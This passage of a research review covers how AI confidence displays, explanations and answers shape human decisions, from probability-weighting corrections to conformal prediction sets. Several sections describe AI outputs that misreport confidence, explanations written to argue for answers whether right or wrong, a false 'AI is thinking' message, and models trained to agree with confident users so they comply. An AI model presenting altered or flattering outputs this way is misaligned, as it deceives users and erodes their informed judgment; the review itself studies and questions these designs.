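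where *p* is the stated probability and *w*(*p*) is the weight people give it. With γ = 1 there is no distortion, and lower values generally mean more. Nizri and colleagues used 0.71, an estimate for Americans from the 53-country survey in *Estimating cumulative prospect theory parameters from an international survey*. At that value, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%.

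The correction runs the function backwards. If people treat 90% as 79%, a designer who wants them to act on 79% should display 90%. The function has no simple inverse, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation:

$$w^{-1}(p) \approx \frac{p^{1/\gamma}}{\big(p^{1/\gamma} + (1-p)^{1/\gamma}\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

They report that the formula's error averages less than one percentage point across the whole scale, but it is larger at the top. Given 79%, the formula returns about 93% instead of 90%. The table compares the formula with an exact inverse at γ = 0.71.

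| Model's estimate | How people treat it if unaltered | Exact correction | Correction in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 30% | 33% | 26% | 26% |
| 50% | 46% | 56% | 56% |
| 70% | 60% | 82% | 85% |
| 80% | 68% | 91% | 94% |
| 90% | 79% | 97% | 100% |

Above about 91%, the formula returns slightly more than 100%, so a display would have to cap it. Even if the weighting function described every reader perfectly, this correction would leave them too confident about likely events. For example, a 79% chance would be displayed as 93%, and readers would treat it as about 84%. The experiment therefore tested a correction for probability weighting plus some extra exaggeration, mostly at the highest probabilities.

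Nizri and colleagues compared five versions of the output:

- the original model's probabilities
- the calibrated probabilities
- the calibrated probabilities with the correction
- the original probabilities with the correction
- probabilities like those in the third version, paired with random outcomes

They tried all five in the loan experiment described earlier, with 35 of the 175 workers seeing each version. Another 150 workers, 30 for each version, imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw a rain forecast for the day, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. The forecast was their only weather information, and they gave no answer before seeing it. After rating, they learned whether it had rained.

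Calibration alone cut the rain model's calibration error from 8.9 percentage points to 0.8, but the correlation between the forecasts and people's ratings barely rose. In the loan experiment, the correlation fell slightly.

The correlation was highest in both experiments when Nizri and colleagues added the correction to the calibrated probabilities. The difference from every other version was statistically significant, except for the difference from the corrected original model in the loan experiment. Trust ratings hardly differed, so the correction changed what people did but had little effect on how much they said they trusted the model.

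### Whether a higher correlation means better decisions

A high correlation means that people's ratings rose and fell with the forecasts, but their decisions could still be wrong. Suppose the bank tells its officers to lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 80%. The correction displays a 70% chance as 85%, so an officer who follows the rule will approve the loan. The officer's decisions may closely track the displayed figures, but loans with a 70% chance of repayment lose the bank $500 each on average.

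The payment scheme in the loan experiment also rewarded extreme ratings. For a loan with a 70% chance of repayment, a worker could expect to earn two cents by giving it a 4 and four cents by giving it a 5. The best strategy was to give a 5 to every loan that was more likely than not to be repaid, and a 1 to the rest. A worker whose ratings rose smoothly with the forecasts would have had a higher correlation but earned less. The earnings might have shown whether the correction improved decisions, but Nizri and colleagues report only the average bonus across all versions, which was 31 cents out of a possible $2.

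More extreme figures can also raise the correlation even if workers' ratings don't change. The correction pushes many forecasts toward 0% and 100%, which makes them look more like yes-or-no answers. Stretching every forecast by the same proportion would not have this effect, because a correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the numbers. Suppose a worker sees forecasts of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% and gives ratings of 1, 1, 5 and 5. The correlation is 0.95. If the display changes to 5%, 26%, 85% and 100% and the worker gives the same ratings, the correlation rises to 0.97.

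Random variation in the ratings makes the effect larger. Suppose people follow the displayed figure but add a random error that is, on average, as large as the spread of the original forecasts. For forecasts of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the correlation is then about 0.71. The altered figures are about 25% more spread out, so the same error matters less and the correlation rises to about 0.78. Some of that increase would be a real benefit, because chance would affect people's decisions less. But any formula that spread the figures out as much would produce the same increase, whether or not people distort probabilities.

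The version with random outcomes was meant to address this concern. Its correlation was significantly lower than that of the corrected calibrated model, although both showed similarly extreme figures, so extreme figures alone were not enough. However, workers learned the outcome after every case, and those with random outcomes had good reason to stop paying attention to the forecasts. The comparison shows that people follow extreme figures more when the outcomes match them. Testing the theory itself would have required an equally extreme display with a different shape.

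Adding the correction to the original, uncalibrated loan model also made its figures more extreme, but it made a negligible difference. This result counts against a purely mechanical explanation.

### How well a designer can know the distortion

A designer has to know how large a distortion is to correct it. Imai, Nunnari and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities*, combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, most of them based on choices between simple gambles. Average sensitivity to probability was 0.68, where 1 would mean no distortion. They estimated a 99% chance that a new study would find people insufficiently sensitive, so the direction of the error is fairly certain.

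The size of the distortion is much less certain. Using many features of the studies, Imai and colleagues could explain only about a fifth of the variation in sensitivity. The best predictor was the method of measurement, which should not matter if people have one stable way of distorting probabilities. They also cite an experiment in which the distortion disappeared when participants saw samples of the possible outcomes alongside the stated odds. A loan officer who has watched hundreds of loans succeed or fail may therefore need no correction, or a different one from someone reading a forecast for the first time.

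Correcting the displayed confidence for a distortion the reader doesn't have can do as much harm as leaving it unaltered. A person with γ = 0.71 who sees an unaltered 80% acts as if it were 68%, which is 12 points too low. If a person with no distortion sees the corrected 94% and believes it, their estimate is 14 points too high.

Some people may not make the right decision whatever figure they are shown. Xu and Dean prove that a designer can produce the right decision only if it lies within the range of decisions the person is willing to make. Their loan manager meets this condition, because the right displayed figure can produce any belief between 0% and 100%. But *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (2025) describes a leading alternative, the bounded log-odds model, in which people's internal sense of probability has upper and lower limits. If a loan officer's upper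 limit is 90%, no display will make that officer act on a 95% chance.

People also discount advice that contains no probabilities to misread. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) asked 377 people to estimate from photographs the probability that someone was over 21. (DGP stands for data-generating process, here the way the advice is produced.) Participants then saw an AI recommendation of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21" and could revise their estimate. On average they moved 7 percentage points toward the recommendation. They moved furthest when it contradicted a strong first opinion, and hardly at all when it confirmed one.

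This pattern is a problem for any correction that depends only on the model's confidence. Two people may see the same 80% and respond differently because one started with an estimate of 10% and the other with 60%. Kovach and colleagues also cite research in which radiologists gave AI advice too little weight relative to their own opinion of an X-ray. Correcting how a radiologist reads 80% would not remove that tendency, though exaggerating the displayed confidence further might offset it.

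Vodrahalli and colleagues' behaviour model takes the person's first answer into account, but the display they derived from it is the same for everyone. Xu and Dean consider tailoring the display to one person. They show that an algorithm can often learn a person's decision rule from past cases in which it gave honest advice, provided that the person sometimes received different advice on cases that looked alike to them.

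The designer may then override people's preferences as well as correct their misreadings. In another of Xu and Dean's examples, a judge understands the numbers but is more lenient toward women. To get the same decision for a man and a woman who should both receive 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the algorithm recommends 0.64 for the man and 0.27 for the woman. In Xu and Dean's model, a judge who disagrees with the algorithm's intended outcomes and knows that it is adjusting its advice will no longer take the figures literally, and the algorithm can then communicate only a rough range.

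Designers can apply the same method to other parts of the output. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) trained a neural network to model how people combine an AI's recommendation with its explanation, as a step toward altering the explanations.

### When a less confident display is better

Designers can suit a display to its readers by understating confidence as well as by exaggerating it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), people benefited from a model that understated its confidence, but the benefit was to judgments they later made without the model.

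In the experiment, 300 participants with no medical training judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed blasts, which are immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each. They then judged another 100, seeing a model's prediction after each answer. Finally, they judged 180 cells with neither the model nor feedback.

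The model was right about 94% of the time. One group saw its original probabilities, which were closer to 50% than its accuracy warranted because the model had learned from averaged human judgments. A second group saw recalibrated probabilities, which were below 10% or above 90% for more than four fifths of the cells. The third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

Participants were far too confident at first. They were right about 69% of the time, but almost half their answers were probabilities of 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Only those who saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The typical gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies fell from roughly 25 percentage points to 20. The accurate probabilities improved calibration no more than the plain labels did.

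Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups, with no reliable difference between them. The people who saw the cautious display learned to be less certain in general, but not which cells to doubt more. The experiment took about an hour, so it does not show whether what they learned would last.

This supports the idea that the best confidence figure to display depends on the reader, but it also makes the designer's choice harder. Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants gained from more confident advice because they followed good advice too rarely, while the cell-image participants gained from more cautious advice because they were too sure of themselves. A trainee radiologist could have both problems, and a display that improved the trainee's diagnoses today might teach them to be overconfident when working alone.

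Feedback could also weaken the effect of altering displayed confidence. In the setup of *Learning to Trust* (2026), a person should accept an AI's answers above 50% confidence when its confidence is normal, but only above 75% when the AI is overconfident. Someone who learns from feedback to raise their threshold this way cancels out the exaggeration. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback and assumed that people would not adapt during the study.

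Not all proponents of altered confidence displays want to hide the alteration from users. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their display can mislead people and say their methods are not yet suitable for practical use. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* rejects covert misreporting. It recommends that designers keep the calibrated probability available and label any altered figure as a separate signal with a stated purpose.

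## The view that outputs should adapt to each person's confidence and trust

People who start with different opinions respond differently to the same 80% confidence figure, so some researchers conclude that a model's output should depend on the person as well as the case. A model might show a different confidence figure to someone who is already sure, give explanations only when trust is low, or agree with people where they feel certain so that they follow its advice in other cases.

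### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that sensible people respond consistently to confidence. For example, a loan officer who approves an application at given levels of human and model confidence should also approve one for which both are at least as high. They prove that a person who decides this way can be unable to make the best decisions with a perfectly calibrated model, even if the person's own confidence is a good guide on average.

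Suppose a loan officer predicts whether each of 400 borrowers will repay. For each borrower, the officer either doubts or expects repayment, and the model shows either a 40% or a 60% chance of repayment.

| | Model displays 40% | Model displays 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Officer doubts repayment | 10 of 100 repaid | 80 of 100 repaid |
| Officer expects repayment | 70 of 100 repaid | 40 of 100 repaid |

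The model is perfectly calibrated, since 80 of the 200 borrowers in the first column repaid (40%) and 120 of the 200 in the second (60%). The officer's opinion is also informative: 55% of the borrowers they expected to repay did so, compared with 45% of the others. But only 40% repaid when the officer expected repayment and the model gave the higher probability. This could happen if some applicants inflated their incomes, causing both the officer and the model to overestimate their chance of repaying.

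The best rule is to predict repayment when either the officer or the model is optimistic, but not both, which is right 75% of the time. An officer is unlikely to discover this rule, because it means treating the model's higher figure as bad news whenever they already expect repayment. Among rules that never treat the higher figure as bad news, the best is to predict repayment unless both are pessimistic, which is right 70% of the time.

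The model's confidence is aligned with the officer's if the chance of repayment never falls when either one rises and the other does not fall. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation:

$$\mathrm{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; b \le b'} \big[P(Y=1 \mid h, b) - P(Y=1 \mid h', b')\big]$$

Here *h* is the person's confidence that the borrower will repay, *b* is the model's, and *Y* = 1 means the borrower repays. The formula gives the largest drop in the repayment rate from any cell to another in which the person and the model are both at least as confident. In the example, this is the 40-point drop down the right-hand column, from 80% to 40%.

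Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also prove that, if a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the best rule without reversals falls short of the best possible rule by at most 2.5 times the alignment error. A small error therefore guarantees a small loss. The loss can still be small when the error is large, as in the example, where the limit is 100 percentage points and the actual loss is 5.

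Their remedy is multicalibration, a method that computer scientists developed to make predictions fair to different groups of people. It requires the model to be calibrated within each group as well as overall. Here, each group contains the cases in which the person has the same level of confidence. Instead of 40%, an officer who doubts repayment would see 10%, and one who expects it would see 70%. Instead of 60%, they would see 80% and 40% respectively. An officer who predicted repayment whenever the displayed figure was above 50% would be right 75% of the time.

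Unlike the exaggerated displays described earlier, these figures are accurate. They show how often borrowers like this one repay, counting only cases where the officer had the same opinion of the borrower. But the officer must give an opinion before seeing the figure, and two officers who disagree will see different figures for the same application. The designer also needs past cases at every level of the officer's confidence.

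A subtler problem is that the adjusted figure already includes the officer's opinion. An officer who expects repayment might see 40% and mentally raise it to 55% because the applicant seems reliable. This counts the same opinion twice, which is the mistake the adjustment was meant to prevent.

The 2023 paper reanalysed 15,063 predictions by 471 people, which Vodrahalli and others had collected on the four tasks described earlier. Alignment was best on the city photographs and worst on the incomes. The city task was also the only one on which people with advice separated the two possible answers better than the model did alone. But the tasks differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that alignment was the reason, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez called for an experiment that varied alignment within one task.

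### A card game with different degrees of alignment

In *Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) recruited 703 people to play an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65, guessed whether a card drawn at random from the pile was red or black, and stated their confidence that it was red. The player then saw a model's estimate of the chance that the card was red and could revise both answers. Each correct final guess earned a point, each wrong one lost a point, and each point was worth 12 pence.

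The model was calibrated by design. Each estimate it displayed applied to two types of pile, one with more red cards than the estimate implied and one with correspondingly fewer. For example, an estimate of 46% might apply to one pile that was 60% red and another that was 32% red.

The experimenters varied alignment by choosing which cards players saw. In one group, each black card in the 60% pile was four times as likely to appear as each red card, and the bias was reversed in the 32% pile. Among piles with the same estimate, these players tended to be more confident of red in the piles that had less of it. In a second group, the opposite bias exaggerated the true difference between the piles. A third group saw a fair sample.

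| Cards shown | Players | Maximum alignment error | Measured calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 102 | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Exaggerated | 100 | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Fair | 99 | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Misleading, with adjusted estimates | 100 | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Players were scored on how often their final guess matched the colour of most cards in the pile. When their first guess didn't match that colour, players who saw exaggerated or fair cards corrected it at least 15 percentage points more often than players who saw misleading cards. When their first guess did match, the exaggerated-card and fair-card groups kept it slightly less often than the misleading-card group, by one point in one group and two in the other. Calibration can't explain the large difference, because the misleading-card group had the lowest measured calibration error of the three.

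But these three groups saw estimates from the same model. The 15-point gain came from changing what people knew about the case, which a designer can rarely do because, for example, a hospital can't choose its patients' symptoms.

The fourth group is the better test of changing an output. These players saw misleading cards, but the experimenters adjusted the model's estimates using data from another 302 people. They sorted the earlier rounds into four levels of player confidence, then divided each level into five bins by the model's estimate. They replaced each estimate with the actual share of red cards in its bin. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and the average error fell by about two-thirds.

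The adjustment raised the share of right final guesses by about two percentage points, both when the first guess was right and when it was wrong. The evidence was strong for right first guesses but weak for wrong ones, where the odds that the adjustment had helped were only about 2.6 to 1. To get this gain, the designers collected data from three times as many people as used the adjusted model. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect finer bins or more data to increase the gain.

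The theory also does not fully explain the results. It concerns the best score a player could reach without reversals, which barely differed between the groups, but their actual scores differed more. One likely reason is that players with exaggerated or fair cards disagreed with the model in more kinds of round, so they had more chances to correct their mistakes using the advice. This fits Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that confidence helps more when people and models make different mistakes.

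### Learning when to follow the model

Alignment might matter more over time, by making a good rule easier to learn. In *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) compare how quickly an ideal learner could find the best rule with and without alignment. If an officer distinguishes four levels of their own confidence and ten levels of the model's, then without alignment they may have to learn what to do in each of 40 combinations. With perfect alignment, they need to learn only four cut-offs, one for each level of their own confidence, and should predict repayment whenever the model's figure is above the cut-off for their level.

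The paper measures the cost of learning by regret, which is the total expected loss over *T* decisions compared with always using the best rule. If |*H*| and |*B*| are the numbers of confidence levels for the person and the model, then in the worst case every learner's regret grows at least as fast as the first expression below. With perfect alignment, a simple learner can keep it to the second:

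$$\sqrt{|H|\,|B|\,T} \qquad\qquad \sqrt{|H|\,T\log T}$$

The number of levels in the model's confidence no longer affects how hard the rule is to learn, so a designer could display a precise percentage.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested this by running learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, even in the group with misleading cards. The exception was the income task, where alignment was worst. For faster learning, it was enough that the chance of the outcome generally rose with the model's confidence at each level of the person's confidence.

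No people took part in this test, and people may not learn the way the algorithms did. The algorithms also learned the outcome of every case, whatever they decided. A bank never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, so its officers would learn only from the loans they approved, and more slowly.

### Estimating when the person is likely to be right

Alignment depends on people's stated confidence, which may be a poor guide to their accuracy. Ma and colleagues tried to estimate each person's chance of being right on a case without relying on that person's confidence.

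Participants again predicted people's incomes. Each participant first judged a few cases, and a program inferred rules that could have produced those judgments. The participant then corrected any rules that did not match their thinking. For each new case, the program applied the rules to similar cases with known answers and calculated how often the rules were right. Someone whose rules worked well for young graduates would get a high estimate of their accuracy on the next young graduate.

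Ma and colleagues used these estimates in three ways. One version showed the person's and the model's chances of being right. The other two changed the workflow or the recommendation without showing the comparison. These two versions used people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see when the model was more likely to be right, and encouraged independent thought when the person was.

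In an experiment with 293 people, all three versions led to more appropriate reliance than showing only the model's confidence, especially when the model was wrong. Team performance also improved, although most ratings of the experience hardly changed. This 2023 result was an early sign that information about the person could help beyond information about the model. The method suits tasks that people can describe with a few rules about factors such as age and education. It would be harder to use with a radiologist, who may not be able to write down what makes a shadow on a scan look suspicious.

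### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

A simpler approach is to ask people how much they trust the model and change the output when they report very high or very low trust. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with lay people answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing invented patients.

Each person worked through 30 problems in the usual two stages, with a simulated model that showed its prediction and confidence. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the model from 0 to 10. Each version of the experiment had 30 lay people or 20 doctors. Working alone, the lay people were right 67% of the time on questions with two options, and the doctors 74% of the time on cases with four. A calibrated model was right 71% of the time, and an overconfident one, used only for the science questions, was right 64%.

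Trust after one problem predicted what people did on the next. When the doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the model's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Correlations between trust and switching to the model's answer ranged from 0.80 to 0.95, but they use averages for each trust level, which smooth out most of the variation between individual decisions.

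Srinivasan and Thomason treat very high and very low trust as biases to correct. However, anyone who follows a model more often will accept more of its mistakes and reject fewer of its correct answers, even if following it is wise on balance.

When trust was below 5, one group saw a short explanation supporting the model's answer. GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, wrote the explanations in advance, with instructions to argue for each answer whether or not it was right. Participants had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, to encourage them to read the explanation. When trust was above 8, another group saw a counter-explanation, which still endorsed the model's answer but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. The model's answer and confidence stayed the same in both cases.

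| Added text | Reliance error it was meant to reduce | Total inappropriate reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporting explanation at low trust | under-reliance fell by 13–31% | fell by 9–38% | rose by 10–19% |
| Counter-explanation at high trust | over-reliance fell by 10–23% | fell by 19–36% | rose by 8–20% |

The ranges cover the two science settings and the diagnosis task. Total inappropriate reliance is the rate of over-reliance plus the rate of under-reliance, so it should fall only if people get better at judging the advice, not if they merely follow it more or less often. All the effects of counter-explanations and most of the effects of supporting explanations were statistically significant.

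These gains apply only to disagreement cases in which trust was already low or high. Randomisation does not fully protect this comparison from bias, because an explanation can change a person's later trust and so which of their cases count. Srinivasan and Thomason also compared the groups on all disagreement cases, whatever the level of trust. The groups with adaptive explanations still did better in nearly every setting, but the gains from counter-explanations were smaller.

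Showing the same explanations every time worked less well, so timing seems to matter, whatever effect explanations have on average. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. On the science questions with the calibrated model, they increased under-reliance when trust was low, perhaps because people had seen too many convincing arguments for wrong answers. Constant counter-explanations helped less than occasional ones, and with the overconfident model, people with high trust did worse with the constant ones than with no explanation.

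Srinivasan and Thomason then combined the two, giving supporting explanations when a person's trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high. With the calibrated model, this combination produced the highest accuracy of the versions they compared, for both the lay people and the doctors.

They also tried slowing people down without giving them more information. On the science questions, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy, so some of the benefit of an explanation may come from the time people spend on it. When trust was below 5, people instead saw a message for ten seconds saying that the AI was thinking. The message was false, since the model did no extra reasoning, and it did not improve their decisions.

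Most of these results come from a simulated model whose mistakes the experimenters assigned at random. In the last experiment, 60 lay people in two groups answered science questions with help from LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model that Meta released in 2024. The model generated ten arguments for each question and gave the answer that most of them supported. In the adaptive group, people with low trust saw an argument for that answer, and people with high trust saw an argument for the other answer if there was one.

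| Measure in disagreement cases | No added text | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |

The gains resembled those with the simulated model, which is encouraging because a real model's mistakes tend to follow patterns that random mistakes lack. But the experiment had no group that always saw explanations, so it does not show that adapting explanations to trust was better than showing them every time.

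The number of participants was small throughout, so a few people with very low trust could supply many of the low-trust cases. When Srinivasan and Thomason instead averaged the results for each person, the trends were similar but much less certain, and most of the low- and high-trust comparisons had fewer than ten people.

All these designs also require an estimate of how much the person trusts the model. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour, using five methods based on information such as the model's recent accuracy and how it compared with the person's own. For new participants, the estimates correlated with reported trust at only 0.25 to 0.51. None of the methods scored above 0.5 on a standard measure of detecting low or high trust, where 1 is perfect.

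For now, a designer would have to keep asking users how much they trust the model. Asking hardly changed behaviour in the experiment, since people were 61.9% accurate when they rated their trust and 60.2% when they didn't. But the participants learned the right answer after every problem. Without such quick feedback, doctors' trust may be less closely tied to the model's performance.

### Agreeing with people so that they listen

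Designers can also change the model's answers to suit what people expect of it. The idea goes back to research on software updates. Suppose a loan model is right for 95% of salaried applicants and 45% of self-employed ones. An officer who has learned this pattern follows the model for salaried applicants and decides the self-employed cases alone, getting 65% of them right. If the two groups are equally common, the model's accuracy is 70%, and the officer and model together reach 80%.

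An update then changes the model's accuracy to 80% for salaried applicants and 75% for self-employed ones, raising its overall accuracy to 77.5%. But if the officer keeps the old habits, joint accuracy falls to 72.5%.

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues measured an update's compatibility by the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also gets right. They proposed penalising the new model during training for mistakes the old model didn't make. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected performance, even if that made the models themselves somewhat less accurate.

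Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, credit such work with some gains but consider its assumptions about human behaviour too simple. In their own account, people ignore the model whenever they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow it with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them in the confident cases. Joint accuracy is then

$$P = p\,a + (1-p)\,\big[(1-d)\,m + d\,u\big]$$

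where *p* is the share of cases in which the person is confident and *a* is their accuracy in those cases. In the unsure cases, the person's accuracy is *u* and the model's is *m*. The model contradicts the person in a share *d* of the confident cases.

Suppose an officer is confident in half the cases and right in 90% of them. In the other half, the officer is right 50% of the time and the model 80%. Joint accuracy is 82% if the model contradicts 20% of the officer's confident answers, but 85% if it never contradicts them, because the officer then always follows it when unsure.

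This account assumes that agreement does no harm, because a confident person would have ignored the correction anyway. In the example, the officer is confidently wrong in 5% of all cases, and the agreeing model agrees with all of those mistakes. If being contradicted would have led the officer to correct three fifths of them without abandoning any right answers, the 3-point advantage would disappear. The assumption that confident people ignore advice is also hard to reconcile with Kovach and colleagues' finding that participants moved furthest toward the model when it contradicted a strong first opinion.

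Amin and colleagues argue that training a model to agree with people where they are confident can make it less accurate where they are unsure, so a single model can't do both well. They therefore trained two models, one to copy people's answers where they are confident and one to give the right answer where they are not. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident, so it does not need to know how confident the person is.

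They tested this combination, or ensemble, on pictures of five everyday objects and five dog breeds. People tend to be confident and accurate about the objects but less so about the breeds.

| System | Accuracy alone | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained to correct | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
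| Ensemble that agrees and corrects | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Amin and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9% (6.0 percentage points) over the ordinary model and 6% (4.2 points) over the single model trained for the team. The ensemble alone was right 82.6% of the time, and adding the person lowered its accuracy by more than seven points, so the team failed the usual test of complementary performance.

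The ensemble was also nearly 13 percentage points more accurate than the ordinary model, whose training Amin and colleagues had stopped early so that people could still contribute. Some of the gain in joint accuracy may therefore have come from better advice and not from the ensemble agreeing with people. A fairer comparison would use an ordinary model that was also right about 83% of the time.

The human decisions in this test were simulated. Amin and colleagues used 4,644 real labels for 500 pictures to estimate which mistakes people make and how confident they are, but their own formula determined when the simulated person followed the advice. A second test, on college admissions, used invented applicants and simulated decisions. The results show how much the ensemble would help if people behaved as the formula assumes. They don't show whether real people listen more to a model that agrees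 with them. Such a model also raises a question of honesty, since it may repeat an answer that the designer has reason to think is wrong.

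## The view that people do better when shown less

Designers can also change a model's output by leaving things out, which doesn't require them to show a false confidence figure or an answer they doubt. The model could show only whether a probability is above a certain level, instead of the exact figure. It could also give a short list of possible answers instead of one, or give no answer in some cases.

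Proponents of showing less argue that people often misuse precise figures and that a simpler signal is harder to misuse. They also argue that a firm recommendation may discourage effort, since a loan officer who sees "approve" may stop reading the application. But someone who uses information well can't gain from seeing less of it, so the case for showing less depends on the mistakes people make.

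### Replacing a number with a threshold

Xu and Dean's loan manager could benefit from seeing less. The bank should lend when the chance of repayment is above 80%, but the manager treats a 90% chance as 75% and refuses the loan. The same manager treats 99% as 91% and approves. Suppose half of the loans above 80% have a 90% chance of repayment and half have a 99% chance, and the screen shows only that the chance is above 80%. If the manager's belief is then the average of 75% and 91%, which is 83%, they will correctly approve both kinds of loan based on true information.

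Seeing only "above 80%" is a problem when the manager knows something that the model doesn't. Suppose they learn that the applicant has just lost a job, which divides the odds of repayment by five. A 99% chance falls to 95%, so the bank should still lend, but a 90% chance falls to 64%, so it shouldn't. A manager who has seen only "above 80%" can't tell which case applies. The right threshold also depends on the stakes, and the bank that loses $9,000 on each default needs a threshold of 90%.

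Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, work out when this trade is worthwhile. If people combine the model's score with their own evidence correctly, showing them the full score is best. If they misjudge the score and the designer knows what evidence they have, then under fairly weak assumptions a two-level signal with the right threshold always does better than the full score.

Designers rarely know what evidence a person has. When they don't, Dreyfuss and Hoong recommend putting the threshold at the score where someone with only the model's score would switch from refusing to approving. This threshold is close to the best one if moving it slightly would barely change who follows the signal, and if the people who follow the signal have evidence similar to everyone else's.

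They tested the idea on 149 US loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist reviewed 60 simplified versions of real loan applications, estimating the chance that the applicant would pay on time and approving or refusing each loan. The specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision, which made 50% the recommended threshold. The experiment compared five conditions: no model, the model's full score, and three signals that each showed only whether the score was above a single threshold (30%, 50% or 70%).

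Specialists made the most accurate decisions with the 50% signal. They were right 4 percentage points more often with it than with the full score, and 6 points more often than without the model. They were also right more often with it than with signals at the other two thresholds, so the signal's simplicity alone does not explain the gain.

In this experiment, the specialists' opinions of an application did not help to predict repayment once the model's score was known. The best policy was therefore to follow the model every time, which would have added about 6 points to the 4-point gain over the full-score group. The result is most relevant to banks that must keep a person in charge for legal or other reasons, even though that person adds nothing to the prediction.

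Specialists also decided about 7% faster with the 50% signal than with the full score, which does not support the idea that people put in more effort when they see less. When given a choice that affected their pay, more than half preferred a two-level signal or no model to the full score.

The gains varied widely. Men and women were about equally accurate without the model, but men gained nearly four times as much from it. Dreyfuss and Hoong used the specialists' past decisions to estimate each person's best threshold. They predicted that about 45% of the specialists should see a threshold other than 50%, and that personal thresholds would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points on average.

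Other people may not benefit at all from being shown less. In a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), showing people a coarser signal worked no better than showing them the full figure.

### Short lists of possible answers

A threshold works for decisions with two options. When there are many possible answers, a designer can show a prediction set, a short list built to contain the right answer in a chosen share of cases. The usual method is conformal prediction, which works with any model that scores the possible answers, even if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

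Suppose a model gives probabilities for three skin conditions, and a designer wants lists that contain the right condition at least 80% of the time.

1. The designer collects past patients whose condition doctors have confirmed and whose records played no part in training the model. Say there are nine.
2. For each patient, the designer subtracts the probability that the model gave to the true condition from 1. A high score means that the model gave the truth a low probability. In order, the nine scores are 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90.
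3. The designer picks a cut-off from these scores. With *n* past patients and an allowed error rate of α, the cut-off is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth score is 0.70.
4. For each new patient, the list includes every condition with a score of 0.70 or less, which means every condition that the model considers at least 30% likely.

| New patient | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm | List shown |
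|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 10% | 5% | eczema |
| B | 45% | 35% | 20% | eczema, psoriasis |
| C | 20% | 42% | 38% | psoriasis, ringworm |

The method works because a new patient from the same population as the other nine is equally likely to have any rank among the ten scores. So there is an 80% chance that the true condition's score is no higher than the eighth-lowest of the nine old scores, in which case the condition is on the list.

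The 80% is an average over patients, so it may not hold for a particular kind of patient. If three quarters of cases are easy, and the lists contain the right answer for 90% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, the average is still 80%. The guarantee can also fail if the clinic begins to see different patients.

In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) report an early randomised trial of such lists. They recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for about a fifth of a second, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a sentence referred to. The tasks had 10 to 20 possible answers.

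For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right answer about equally often, but the conformal sets were shorter when the model was more certain. Participants knew how often the lists were right, could choose an unlisted answer, and saw the correct answer after each trial.

The last two columns of the table give the gain in accuracy from conformal sets, measured in standard deviations of people's scores.

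| Task | Accuracy of the model's top answer | Average length of set | Gain over no help | Gain over three-answer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 67.2% | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
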